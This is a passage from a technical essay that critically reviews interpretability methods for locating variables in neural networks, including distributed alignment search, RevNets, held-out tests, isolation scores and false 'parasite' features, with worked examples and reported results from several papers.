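All these measures are open to the objection that no principle determines how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy is worth. Suppose that a rotation reaches an IIA of 0.80 for some variable and a RevNet reaches 1.00. Whether we conclude that the network represents the variable perfectly depends on whether we accept a map as complex as the RevNet. Sutter and colleagues leave that decision to be made case by case. Vergara-Browne and colleagues find no principled way to choose a single combination of program length and score, so they report the entire curve. Gauderis and colleagues let the user decide how much error is acceptable.

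Description length does not fully escape the problem. It measures the map and the corrections to its predictions in the same unit, bits, but the number of bits needed for the map depends on what the sender and receiver have agreed in advance. If their prior gives the final map a high probability, encoding it takes almost no bits. Pimentel and colleagues point out that one can always "hack" the prior in this way. The online code has no explicit prior, but its length depends on the architecture, the initial weights and the optimiser, which both sides share in advance and which are not counted in the length.

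Information theory guarantees only that changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program by no more than a fixed number of bits. The choice of language therefore hardly matters for very long programs, but it could matter more than anything else for an alignment map that takes a few hundred bits to describe. Vergara-Browne and colleagues, for example, don't count the Python libraries they use as part of a program's length. An interpreter with a built-in command for hierarchical equality would be equally legitimate in theory, and the whole behaviour would then take almost no bits to describe.

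I think the objection succeeds against any single number that is supposed to show whether a network has a variable.

But many comparisons don't need an exchange rate. Sutter and colleagues trained networks to follow one of two equivalent algorithms. The true algorithm scored clearly higher than the other when the interventions used rotations, and about the same when they used RevNets, so it comes out ahead at any exchange rate that gives simplicity some weight.

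The choice of code also matters less when researchers use the same one for a trained network and its control. Voita and Titov compared real and random tags at ELMo's layer 0 with ten probes. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of the probes, but description length was shorter for the real tags with all ten. Other reasonable codes might give a different ranking, so researchers can try several and report whether it changes.

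The exchange rate does matter when only a complex map succeeds, as at the third layer of the network for hierarchical equality. We would conclude that this layer still holds the two equalities in usable form only if we allowed a complex map. Comparing IIA with that of an untrained network doesn't help much, because RevNets align the later layers of untrained networks fairly easily too. Comparing online codes might help, since a RevNet that only had to unfold an existing variable should need fewer labels than one that had to compute it.

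The result would still depend on which pairs the sender puts in the later blocks. If the same names or objects recur, a map that has memorised them will predict each new block well and get a short code, but if every block introduces new ones, it will predict them poorly and the code will be longer. On the untrained Pythia model, where the RevNet failed on names it had not seen in training, the two arrangements would give very different code lengths.

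## Does the intervention work on entities and contexts it was not trained on?

Researchers normally evaluate an alignment map on base-source pairs excluded from its training. This detects a map that has memorised whole pairs, but the entities, contexts and variable values in a new pair may all have appeared in other pairs during training. A stricter test uses held-out counterfactuals, which are pairs whose entities, contexts or variable values did not occur in the training data.

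### Grades of held-out test

Suppose researchers train a map for hierarchical equality on pairs drawn from 1,000 inputs. The map could memorise two truth values for each input, L and R, which takes only 2,000 bits. It could then get the counterfactual label for any pair by comparing the source's L with the base's R, so testing it on new pairs of the same inputs would not reveal the memorisation. The test would reveal a map that memorised answers pair by pair, because there are 999,000 pairs of different inputs and the map would fail on any it hadn't seen.

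Stricter tests rule out more kinds of memory, but each leaves some way to pass. Most of the examples below come from indirect object identification, where the variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named:

| What is new in the test | Example | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Two training sentences that never occurred together | A memory of each sentence's variable |
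| Sentences | Known names in a new arrangement | A memory of each name |
| Entities | Names that never occurred in training | A memory of each template, if a template always has the same order of names |
| Templates | A new story about known people | A memory of each name |
| Values of the variable | Cities in countries that never occurred in training | Copying the source's finished answer |
| Input distribution | Prices in lira after training on dollars | A memory of whatever the shift leaves unchanged, such as the numbers |

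A good test uses new names and new templates together, because an intervention tested on only one of these could still rely on what it memorized about the other. Some variables have too few values to test on held-out ones. For example, the giver can only be the first or second person named, so there is no third value to hold out, while a variable for a city's country has many.

### New names in Pythia

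In their main experiments on indirect object identification, Sutter and colleagues used different sentences for training and testing but let the same names appear in both. RevNets reached perfect IIA in untrained Pythia models on this split. In an appendix, they repeated the experiment with no names shared between training and testing. They used the 410-million-parameter model and intervened at layer 12, halfway through the network. They tested both a rotation and a RevNet, each on the model with random weights and on the fully trained one.

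On the new names, even the RevNet could no longer produce an alignment in the untrained model. In the trained model, the RevNet still reached perfect IIA, and the rotation did fairly well. Changing the names therefore restored the difference between the trained and untrained models that had disappeared with the RevNet on familiar names.

In the body of their paper, Sutter and colleagues describe the result as a failure of the learned map to generalise, which is true only of the untrained model. The experiment is valuable as a control because the same class of map, trained in the same way, did generalise in the trained model, so the different results reflect a difference between the two networks.

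In this task, the map has to read from the source whether the giver is the first or the second person, and write this into the base so that the network outputs the right one of the base's two names. In an untrained network, the map has to do both by itself. It can learn to do this for every name on a list without learning anything that applies to a new name.

A trained network may represent the variable independently of the names. Earlier work on GPT-2, a small language model, found four attention heads (components that move information between token positions) that carry one signal for the position of the giver's name and another for which name it is. If Pythia has a similar position signal, a map that finds it will work for any name the model can handle.

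Sutter and colleagues changed the names in the base and the source together, so their result doesn't show whether the map failed at reading or at writing. Changing only the source names would test reading, because the answer is always one of the base's names, while changing only the base names would mainly test writing.

The experiment also covers only one task and one layer of one model. A useful extension would be to repeat it on the two smallest Pythia models, which never learn the task. If a RevNet also succeeded on new names in those models, it would probably be relying on something that training provides in general, such as a representation of repeated words. The perfect score in the larger model would then be weaker evidence that the model uses the variable.

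### How a benchmark holds data out

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes held-out data. In the part on locating variables, participants submit a map and the place in the network where it should act. Each task has a training set, a validation set, a public test set and a private test set. For indirect object identification, the private test set contains names and direct objects that do not appear in the public training or test data.

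Other tasks vary the context, so a map can't succeed just by detecting the form of a question. The arithmetic questions use six wordings for each pair of numbers. In RAVEL, a set of questions about cities, the map has to locate a city's country, continent or language. Half of the sources are questions about a different attribute from the one in the base, and the other half are random Wikipedia sentences that mention the city.

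A private test set mainly prevents participants from tuning their methods on the test data. It may or may not contain anything new, depending on the task. For example, the multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects all have the same form, with 110 for training and 50 in the private test set.

Mueller and colleagues ran DAS and several other methods on the benchmark. One of their comparisons swaps the whole hidden state, which needs no training. The table gives IIA in per cent for some of the variables:

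| Variable | Model | DAS, average over layers | DAS, best layer | Whole hidden state, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right choice, colour questions | Gemma-2 | 79 | 96 | 69 |
| Position of the right choice, colour questions | Llama-3.1 | 78 | 93 | 69 |
| Position of the right choice, science questions | Llama-3.1 | 74 | 84 | 72 |
| Continent of a city | Gemma-2 | 75 | 84 | 64 |
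| Country of a city | Gemma-2 | 57 | 67 | 57 |
| Carried one in addition | Llama-3.1 | 52 | 66 | 46 |
| Carried one in addition | Gemma-2 | 31 | 37 | 36 |

DAS was the best method overall, but it didn't do well on every variable. Mueller and colleagues consider the addition result for Gemma-2 no better than chance and see only faint signs of a carry-the-one variable in Llama-3.1. They suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may represent it in a form that a rotation misses. Carrying the one is a plausible way to add, but DAS could not impose it on these models.

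For the colour questions, Mueller and colleagues also tried to locate the answer itself. Swapping the whole hidden state reached 100% at the best layer in all three models. This swap has no learned parameters, so it would pass any held-out test the network can handle, but it shows only that the answer is somewhere in that hidden state. The position of the right choice is a better target because its counterfactual label differs from the source's answer. If the third choice is right in the source, the network should output the letter of the third choice in the base.

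The benchmark's new names appear in indirect object identification, the one task that Mueller and colleagues don't score by IIA. Instead, they measure how far the difference between the network's scores for the two names is from the value the algorithm predicts. DAS had a mean squared error of 1.93 for the giver's position in GPT-2, compared with 2.26 for swapping whole attention heads. These figures provide little evidence about whether the Pythia result would hold elsewhere.

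Nonlinear maps have since entered the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team submitted two methods for locating variables and made significant gains with low-dimensional and nonlinear maps. The test sets were private, so it is unlikely that these maps memorised the test data. But a nonlinear map may score higher because it is better at finding variables in the network or because it is better at computing them itself, and ranking methods on trained networks can't distinguish the two. Scoring each submission on an untrained network too, with the same private test data, would show how much of the gain depends on what the network learned.

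### Predicting when the network will fail

If an intervention has found a variable that the network really uses, it should reveal something about inputs that confuse the network. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this by trying to predict which questions a Llama model with 8 billion parameters would answer correctly. They call their main method counterfactual simulation:

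1. Use DAS to locate a variable with ordinary prompts.
2. Take a new prompt, for example one with prices in lira instead of dollars.
3. Copy the variable's part of the hidden state from the new prompt into several ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly.
4. Count how often the edited runs give the output that the algorithm predicts. The more often they do, the more likely it is that the model's answer to the new prompt is right.

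Huang and colleagues did not retrain the rotation on the new prompts, so this is a held-out test with a shifted distribution. They compared the method with the model's confidence in its answers and with linear probes trained to predict correctness. The score is again AUROC, here for ranking questions the model got right above those it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5.

Changing the dollar sign to a lira sign reduced the model's accuracy on the price task from 96% to 91%. A probe on the last token of the prompt scored 0.955 on dollar prompts but only 0.627 on lira prompts, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.907 and 0.856. In indirect object identification, changing the language of the names reduced the model's accuracy from 98% to 83%. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.997, while the best confidence score reached 0.767.

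Huang and colleagues tested ten such shifts across five tasks, and their method, counterfactual simulation, was the best on eight. In one task with longer prompts, it scored 0.860, while the model's confidence in the words of its answer scored 0.931.

Huang and colleagues also compared AUROC with IIA for variables at different locations in the model. The two generally rose together, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some hidden states in early layers had high IIA but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these early variables easily, whether or not it answers correctly. They suggest that when two locations have similar IIA, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts correctness.

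That is sensible advice for choosing a location, but good predictions are weaker evidence for a variable than they seem. In the basic version of the method, the algorithm's predicted output is the model's answer to the new prompt. A map that had learned to do the task by itself would agree with the model exactly when the model was right, so it would be an excellent predictor. A rotation trained on ordinary prompts is unlikely to solve questions that the model gets wrong. A RevNet might solve some, so researchers who use nonlinear maps in this way would need to repeat the test with an untrained network.

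### Why generalisation might matter for explanation

In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues use held-out tests for more than guarding against overfitting. They accept that with unrestricted maps, almost any network implements almost any algorithm. They count this as implementation because such a map gives complete control over the network's answers, but they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much.

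They argue that if we only wanted to explain how one fixed system handles one fixed list of inputs, it would be hard to see what more we could ask for. But we almost always want to know what a system will do beyond the small sample of behaviour we have observed, and we may also want to predict what it will do after further training. A task such as "judge whether two things are the same" also has no complete list of cases. A good explanation therefore supports predictions about new cases.

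Their example is a child who solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. We might explain this by saying the child works out both equalities and then compares them. This explanation predicts that the child will also succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as the child can tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If the child fails, the child's mental representation of sameness works only within a limited domain.

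The same reasoning applies to a learned intervention. A new input has to set the variable correctly without the researcher's help. Geiger and colleagues see little hope of this unless the map relies on features that the network itself uses. They warn that a variable found by training might exist only on the narrow set of inputs used to find it, and that this risk grows as the maps become more powerful.

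Predictions beyond the tested inputs also have a practical use. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) considers how to assess the risk posed by an AI model if one's livelihood depended on the assessment. Potts would rely mainly on adversarial tests of behaviour for now, and invest in interpretability partly for the time when those tests start to fail. An intervention that works only on inputs whose results are already known would help little then.

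### A map can generalise by itself

The argument has a gap, because a held-out test measures how well the network and the map generalise together. In the hierarchical equality task, Sutter and colleagues drew new random vectors for every input, so every test pair consisted of entities the map had never seen. Their RevNet still did well in an untrained network. That network had learned nothing about equality, so the general rule must have come from training the map.

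One likely reason the RevNet generalised to new vectors but not to new names is the variety of its training data. When a limited list of names keeps recurring, the RevNet can reduce the loss by memorising them. Fresh vectors never recur, so it has to learn a general comparison. Comparing four numbers is also easier than comparing two names after twelve random layers have mixed them with the rest of a sentence. If variety is the main reason, a RevNet trained on many thousands of names might align the untrained Pythia on new names too, and the margin that the separate names restored would shrink again.

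Geiger and colleagues describe the maps required by Sutter and colleagues' theorem as strikingly hard to learn, even for RevNets. That matches the results for the algorithm that carries x1 forward, but RevNets learned the other two algorithms for the same task almost perfectly. The difficulty of learning a false map is therefore a weak safeguard.

A high score on new entities needs the same control as any other score. Researchers should also train the map on an untrained network, with equally varied data, and test it on the same held-out entities. The amount by which the trained network outscores the untrained one is the evidence for a variable. But it doesn't show that the network uses the variable, because a connection like the one DAS made from grammatical number to "dog" and "give" would probably work on new sentences too.

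### A real variable can fail the test

A failure on new entities can be misleading too, because the map may have learned the variable imperfectly. Suppose that a network holds a variable along a direction u, where −d/2 means false and +d/2 means true, and the later layers only check the sign. By coincidence, the training names also vary along a perpendicular direction t, by the same amount and in step with the variable. A map could then swap values along u, or along the mixture

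a = (u + t) / √2

When the base is false and the source is true, the source differs from the base by d along both u and t on the training names. Swapping along a moves the base by d along u, from −d/2 to +d/2, as swapping along u would. The later layers ignore t, so both swaps give the same training loss.

On new names, the coincidence is gone and the source differs from the base only along direction u. Swapping along u still works, but swapping along direction a moves the base by only d/2, to 0, the border between false and true. IIA could fall to the guessing rate even though the network stores the variable in the same place and uses it in the same way for every name. This may partly explain why the rotation did worse than the RevNet on new names in the trained Pythia, although a partly curved representation would have the same effect.

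Training on more names would fix the problem in this example, since the coincidence would disappear. But a map may also fail in a new context because the network holds the variable in only one context. For example, the network could compare shapes in one part of the hidden state and arrows in another. A map trained on shapes would then fail on arrows, even though the network has a variable for whether two shapes are the same. The failure would refute only the claim that the network has one variable for sameness in general.

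Researchers can tell these cases apart by training more maps. If a map trained on both shapes and arrows works on a third kind of object, the first map's training was probably too narrow. If a map trained on arrows works on arrows, but neither map works on the other's objects, two separate variables are more likely. Every new map needs fresh held-out data and its own control, since each round of training could teach the map the rule itself.

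Sometimes the network can't do the task on the new inputs. When Huang and colleagues rephrased the templates for indirect object identification, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 71%. An intervention may fail on the remaining 29% because the variable has the wrong value or is missing. Mueller and colleagues avoid this problem by discarding every pair in which the model gets the base or the source wrong. This makes IIA easier to interpret, but it also removes the cases that Huang and colleagues used to check whether an intervention fails when the network does. Reporting IIA separately for inputs that the network gets right and wrong would keep both kinds of evidence.

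## Does the intervention change one variable only, alone and in combination?

An intervention can work on new names and contexts and still change more than its variable. If a network holds two separate variables, swapping one should leave the other unchanged, and swapping both should have the effect the algorithm predicts for the pair. A map trained only to produce the right answer after a single swap may fail both tests.

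### Two changes that cancel out

In hierarchical equality, L and R are both true for a base such as (A, A, B, B), so the answer is True. Making either one false changes the answer to False, but making both false leaves it True because the two equalities still agree. A map that has learned to push the output towards False gets both single swaps right and the double swap wrong.

For a base with L true and R false, the push would have to go the other way. A shortcut that works for every base would therefore push the output away from the base's answer whenever a swapped value differs from the base's. It would get all single swaps right and fail only on double swaps in which both values change. If L and R are each true half the time, those are a quarter of double swaps, so its IIA on double swaps would still be 75%.

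Published experiments often include double swaps in the training data. Sutter and colleagues swapped only L in a third of cases, only R in another third and both in the rest, and tested their maps on the same mixture. The shortcut would score 92% on this mixture. Their most complex RevNet scored just over 80% in an untrained network, so it may have failed every double swap in which both values changed. Geiger and colleagues also mixed single swaps with double swaps from two sources, so the same doubt applies to their IIA of 0.88 at intervention size 1. The near-perfect scores in trained networks rule out the shortcut, but those maps were trained on double swaps, so their success doesn't show that two separately learned swaps combine correctly. Testing that requires withholding double swaps from training.

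The double swap also has a flaw, because an edit that does nothing leaves the answer at True and passes. Scoring the three swaps together is safer, with credit given only if both single swaps produce False and the double swap produces True. Guessing would then succeed an eighth of the time, and neither the shortcut nor an edit that does nothing would ever succeed.

### Tests on combinations

At least four tests are possible. In the table, (true, false) stands for an input with L true and R false:

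| Test | Example | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld double swap | Base (true, true), both values from source (false, false) | True |
| Two different sources | Base (true, true), L from (false, true), R from (true, false) | True, although both sources have the answer False |
| Either order | Swap L and then R, or R and then L | The same answer |
| Later variable | Replace x1 at an early layer, then copy L from a later layer of that run into a third input | The third input's answer changes as if its L had the new value |

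The second test is stricter than the first. If both values came from one source, a map could pass by copying that source's answer. With two sources, as in the table, copying either source's answer gives the wrong result.

The order of two swaps can't matter if one map holds both variables in separate coordinates, because each swap overwrites only its own variable's coordinates. Order can matter if each variable has a separately trained map, because the maps' directions may overlap. Suppose each map uses a single direction and the cosine between the two directions is 0.5. The second swap then moves the hidden state along the first direction by half as much as along its own, which partly undoes the first swap. With two rotations, the swaps give the same result in either order for all inputs only if the rotations' subspaces are perpendicular.

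The last test checks how an edit reaches the output. If the network computes L from x1, replacing x1 should update L at the later layer. A map that changes the output by another route could give the right final answer but leave L unchanged. The formal definition of an alignment in Sutter and colleagues covers such chains, in which the source run has itself been edited.

Their theorem also covers them, along with swaps of several variables at once, so an unrestricted map could pass all four tests. Even a trained map might pass without finding anything. If a RevNet itself computes L and R and puts them in separate coordinates, single swaps give its inverse all four combinations of truth values, so a double swap adds no new combination. The four tests can detect a map that only pushes the output, but their results, like any other score, need to be compared with those from an untrained network.

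There is little evidence on how well single swaps combine. Geiger et al. and Sutter et al. give one score for each mixture of swaps, which doesn't measure this. Researchers have done much more work on whether an edit leaves other variables unchanged.

### Changing the continent but not the language

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, test this with the attributes of cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. A city, for example, has a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. Suppose an edit is meant to give Paris the continent of Tokyo. It should change the answer to "Paris is in the continent of" from "Europe" to "Asia", but "People in Paris speak" should still continue with "French". Each attribute gets two scores:

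- The cause score is the share of edits that produce the source's value when the prompt asks about the target attribute.
- The isolation score is the share of edits that preserve the base's value when the prompt asks about another attribute, averaged over the other attributes.

The disentangle score is the average of isolation and effect on the target. An edit that does nothing scores about 50%, because it has near-perfect isolation and almost no effect on the target. On new entities in Llama 2 7B, swapping the whole hidden state scored 40.5%, a sparse autoencoder scored 48.6%, and DAS scored 56.5%, only about 6.5 points above an edit that does nothing.

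Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, measure the floor more exactly for the version of this task in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. In Gemma-2, swapping a random subspace scored 50% for a city's country, 55% for its language and 61% for its continent, averaged over layers. The floor is probably highest for continents because two cities often share one. The benchmark's average of 57% for DAS on countries is therefore only seven points above the score for a random subspace.

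Ordinary DAS trains only for the cause score. Huang and colleagues introduced multi-task DAS, which trains for both:

loss = CE(answer about the target attribute, source's value) + average of CE(answer about another attribute, base's value)

CE is the cross-entropy, and the average runs over all the other attributes. The extra term raised the disentangle score from 56.5% to 60.1% on new entities, and from 57.3% to 65.6% on new prompt templates. With ordinary DAS, swapping a city's continent also changed its time zone 62% of the time, whereas multi-task DAS, which includes the extra term, kept most such side effects small.

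Country and language remained hard to separate, as did latitude and longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with both pairs, so the cause probably lies in the network. Huang and colleagues treat this as a finding about how the model organises its knowledge, and they don't assume that every pair can be separated.

The isolation score assumes that the attributes are independent. But a network might compute a city's continent from its country. Changing Paris's country to Japan should then also change its continent to Asia, and the isolation score would penalise an edit that correctly targeted the country variable. Multi-task DAS would train the map to break this connection. Researchers therefore need to say which other variables should change before they can treat a side effect as an error.

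Training for isolation also makes isolation a weaker test. Multi-task DAS is trained to preserve the same attributes it is tested on, though with other entities or prompts, while ordinary DAS is not trained to preserve any. Leaving one attribute out of the second term would restore part of the test. For example, researchers could train the map to preserve a city's language and time zone, then check whether it also preserves the city's latitude.

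### A second network that chooses the edit

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, gave the search far more freedom. A hypernetwork is a network that produces settings for another computation. Theirs is a transformer that reads a description such as "the country of a city", together with the target model's hidden states for the base and the source. It then chooses which tokens to pair and which subspace to swap between them. For the subspace, it computes a vector v and applies the reflection

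H = I − 2vvᵀ / (vᵀv)

to a learned set of perpendicular directions. The directions stay perpendicular, so each edit is still a linear swap. But the choice of subspace can now depend on the inputs in a nonlinear way, which an ordinary rotation doesn't allow.

The table shows results on Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, averaged over the five types of entity. In the symmetric version, training encourages the hypernetwork to choose the same location whether an input serves as the base or the source:

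| Method | Cause (%) | Isolation (%) | Disentangle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task DAS | 64.4 | 87.4 | 76.0 |
| HyperDAS, one per entity type | 72.5 | 96.8 | 84.7 |
| Symmetric HyperDAS, one per entity type | 64.1 | 89.8 | 76.9 |
| Symmetric HyperDAS, all types together | 12.0 | 97.6 | 54.8 |

The last row shows why the combined score should be read alongside its two parts. This version rarely changed the attribute it was supposed to change, succeeding only 2% of the time for Nobel laureates. Most of its 54.8% combined score came from leaving everything unchanged.

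The best version often reads an attribute from the last token of a city's name and writes it to the token before. Sun and colleagues point out that if a variable has one location, reading and writing should both use it. When they enforced this, almost all of the average advantage over multi-task DAS disappeared. Most of the drop came from verbs, though. Over the other four types, the symmetric version averaged 80.5%, against 75.6% for multi-task DAS, so not all of the gains depend on reading and writing in different places.

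Sun and colleagues worry that such a powerful method may steer the model instead of finding a variable in it, and their own experiments give reasons for concern. The hypernetwork is given the attribute to change. If it could also detect which attribute the prompt is about, it could make an edit only when the two match. This would give excellent isolation without a separate subspace for any attribute. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues hid the attribute in the base prompt from the hypernetwork. But some RAVEL prompts begin with a worked example, such as "Toronto is in Canada", so the hidden state at the next city's name may still reveal which attribute comes next.

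The second problem is that the hypernetwork can blend hidden states from many tokens during training, but must pair individual tokens one to one in the final test. Sun and colleagues added a penalty to discourage blending. When they made the penalty too strong, the hypernetwork instead learned to blend all the hidden states. It still scored about 94% on causing and isolating changes when blending was allowed, but failed completely when they required one-to-one pairs. They regard the blended edit as closer to steering than to interpretation, so a score that high does not rule out steering.

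### Position and letter in multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions test isolation more sharply. Suppose a base question labels its options X, C, P and A, and C is right. A source question uses K, B, Q and D, and D is right. Transferring only the position of the right option from the source to the base should make the model answer A, the label of the base's fourth option. Copying the source's answer letter gives D, and leaving the base answer unchanged gives C.

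Muratore and Mathis break down results on such questions by what differs between base and source. When only the position differs, copying the source's answer is enough. When only the letters differ, doing nothing is enough. Only pairs that differ in both can show whether the edit changes position and leaves the letters alone:

| What differs | DAS, IIA (%) | Programmable Semantic Interventions, IIA (%) |
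|---|---|---|
| Position only | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Letters only | 89.5 | 91.4 |
| Both | 85.6 | 79.3 |

The averages, about 92% and 90%, therefore substantially overstate how well the methods isolate the position. Among 44 pairs in which copying the source's letter would be wrong, DAS produced the right letter 77% of the time, the new method 67%, and swapping the whole hidden state 46%. Both learned subspaces do separate position from letter to some extent.

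### Requests without a source

In Programmable Semantic Interventions, the researcher lists the possible answers and states how a swap should change the choice among them, without having to specify a full algorithm. The method doesn't need correct answers either, because the target comes from the frozen model's own probabilities for the listed answers, including on questions the model gets wrong. Training then looks for a linear subspace whose swaps follow the stated rule.

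Muratore and Mathis also trained a controller that makes edits without a source. It receives a request, such as "answer as though the third option were right", and computes a change within the learned subspace. It fulfilled 94.8% of held-out requests on colour questions in Gemma-2. On requests about the carried 1 in addition problems, it fulfilled 63.7%, compared with 50% by chance.

The held-out test shows that the controller works on new prompts, but not that it can handle a new value of the variable or a combination of variables. Its training had already covered the whole range of possible requests. Half of the training requests were probabilities that the model had assigned on other prompts, and half were random mixtures of the listed answers.

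Successful control also does not show that the subspace holds only one variable. The same kind of controller fulfilled 81.7% of requests in a subspace found by DAS and 83.9% in one spanned by the directions of greatest variation in the hidden states, which are found without using any information about option positions. A random subspace reached only 34.2%, so the choice of subspace matters, but a subspace can be useful for control without being specific to the variable.

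In the addition task, the edit shifts the model's choice between the sum with the carry and the sum without it, as intended, but also disturbs other parts of the calculation. The controller succeeds 93.2% of the time when only those two sums count as possible answers. When the model can write any number, success falls to 63.7%, because the model often writes a number that is neither sum.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* never swaps two variables together, although its indirect object identification task would allow it. The benchmark's algorithm for that task predicts the difference between the two names' scores by adding a constant, a contribution from the giver's position and a contribution from the giver's name. Swapping both variables should therefore shift the difference by the sum of the two single shifts. Accuracy would miss much of this, because swapping the name variable alone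 never changes the right answer, so an intervention that does nothing scores 100% on it. The size of the shift could be tested, but even a perfect result would be weaker evidence than a correct double swap in hierarchical equality. Two unrelated pushes on the output can also add up to the right shift, but two pushes towards False cannot produce the True that a double swap in hierarchical equality can require.

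## Can a false variable pass these controls?

A false variable can pass these controls even when the map is not very flexible. In the best-documented cases, a linear map combined two directions that a trained network keeps separate, and the combination behaved like a variable even on data held out of training.

### An unused signal and a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange et al., 2024) described an early case in the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2. A transformer has a running hidden state, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. A feed-forward block reads this stream, expands it to four times as many coordinates, and compresses the result with a matrix before adding it back. In the smallest GPT-2, the expanded vector has 3,072 coordinates and the stream has 768. The matrix therefore maps at least 2,304 perpendicular directions to zero,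 so changes along them can't affect the block's output.

Activations can differ between inputs even along a direction u that the network ignores. Let w be a direction that could change the answer, but along which activations hardly vary between the inputs of the task. Makelov and colleagues call u causally disconnected and w dormant. Swapping along either one alone does almost nothing, because the network ignores u and the source and base have nearly the same value along w. But DAS can swap along a mixture of the two, as it can to connect grammatical number to "dog", and the difference along u then changes the output through w.

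Makelov and colleagues looked for a real example by training DAS on indirect object identification to find the variable that records which of the two names is repeated. They measured how far each swap closed the gap between the two names' scores (100% makes them level) and how often it reversed the model's preference. They then repeated the swap without the part of the direction that later computation ignores. For the residual stream, they removed the part that can't be read by three attention heads known to copy the answer.

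| What they swapped | Gap closed (%) | Preferences reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in a feed-forward block | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same without its ignored part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same without its ignored part | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |

In the feed-forward block, most of the effect depended on the ignored part. Swapping the whole activation, which transfers everything the block holds about the names' positions, moved the scores slightly the wrong way. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the block's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so this kind of effect doesn't depend on anything the block learned.

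The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, and they consider it faithful. They recommend searching the residual stream because the information can't reach later layers without passing through it. I would still be cautious about the direction's 74.8% reversal rate. Swapping the whole stream transfers every difference between the two prompts at that point, yet it reverses only 54.8% of preferences, so part of the direction's effect may come from how it was trained.

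### A dispute about the test

Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). (Geiger is an author of both papers.) They regard the 4.2% result as a failed search, since GPT-2 itself gets 91.6% of the sentences right, and they wouldn't have reported a variable on that evidence. They also object to the gap measure, because a swap that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 closes about half the gap without changing the answer.

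In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to change which fact a larger GPT-2 recalled, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to return the source's answer and would probably fail on any other fact, a failure that an ordinary held-out test would have shown.

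Their main objection is that a faithful direction can also lose its effect when the part of it that doesn't affect the output is removed. They use a network whose three neurons hold x, 0 and x for an input x, and whose output is twice the second neuron plus the third. Only the third neuron carries x to the output, so swapping it is clearly faithful. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the swap changes the output from 1 to 5. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with the second part alone changes the output only to 1.8.

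This counterexample works only if the remaining part is not rescaled before the swap. Wu and colleagues note that the original experiments rescaled it to length one, and they say this makes the problem worse. But with rescaling, the swap sets the neurons to 1, 1.6 and 1.8, and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the faithful direction passes.

A false direction that mixes the first two neurons also gives 5 after rescaling. This network has a single output, which responds to only one direction, so every swap reduces to that direction once its ignored part is removed. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where 768 directions leave the block. But Wu and colleagues correctly point out that natural differences between inputs can include directions that a later layer ignores. A faithful direction can therefore have an ignored part, so finding an ignored part doesn't prove that the variable is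 false.

### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues accept this point and define false variables differently. They start from two kinds of direction:

- A discriminative direction separates the inputs into two classes. All inputs of one class lie beyond a threshold on one side, and all inputs of the other class lie beyond it on the other side.
- A steering direction controls the output. Moving the hidden state far enough one way produces one behaviour, and moving it far enough the other way produces the other.

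A map has found a parasite feature if it joins a discriminative direction and a steering direction that are causally unrelated in the network. The network may use the discriminative direction for something else, and the steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues described a special case, in which the discriminative direction has no effect on the network's output.

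Sutter and colleagues don't define "unrelated" precisely, but they offer two conditions that should usually be sufficient: the directions concern unrelated concepts, such as gender and verb number, and moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect where the steering direction changes the output.

They prove that an invertible linear map can turn such a pair into an apparent variable if the classes are far enough apart. The map reads the difference between source and base along the discriminative direction, amplifies it, and writes it partly along the steering direction. The amplification must be large enough that a swap between classes changes the output, but small enough that a swap within a class does not.

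To see how lenient this is, suppose that inputs lie between 2 and 2.2 along the discriminative direction if they belong to one class, and between −2.2 and −2 if they belong to the other. Along the steering direction, all inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the output changes only below −5 or above 5. In a swap between classes, the inputs differ by at least 4 along the discriminative direction, and the map may have to push the state by 6 along the steering direction, so it must amplify the difference by at least 1.5. In a swap within a class, the inputs differ by at most 0.2 and the push must be less than 4, so any amplification from 1.5 to just under 20 works for both kinds of swap.

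A rotation can't amplify. In the construction for rotations, the discriminative direction contributes only half its difference to the push, which here may be as little as 2. For the construction to work, the classes would have to lie more than 6 from the centre instead of 2. Rotations can therefore find parasite features too, but only if the network separates the classes much more strongly.

Sutter and colleagues rotated the whole hidden state, applied an invertible linear step to the first two coordinates, and swapped only the first. When only one coordinate is swapped, this map can produce every edit that a full linear map can, because any reading direction and writing direction lie in a common plane. By the count used earlier, these edits have 8,190 free parameters in a model with 4,096 coordinates, against 4,095 for a rotation. Sutter and colleagues therefore understate the map's power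 for such swaps when they describe it as only marginally more expressive than a rotation.

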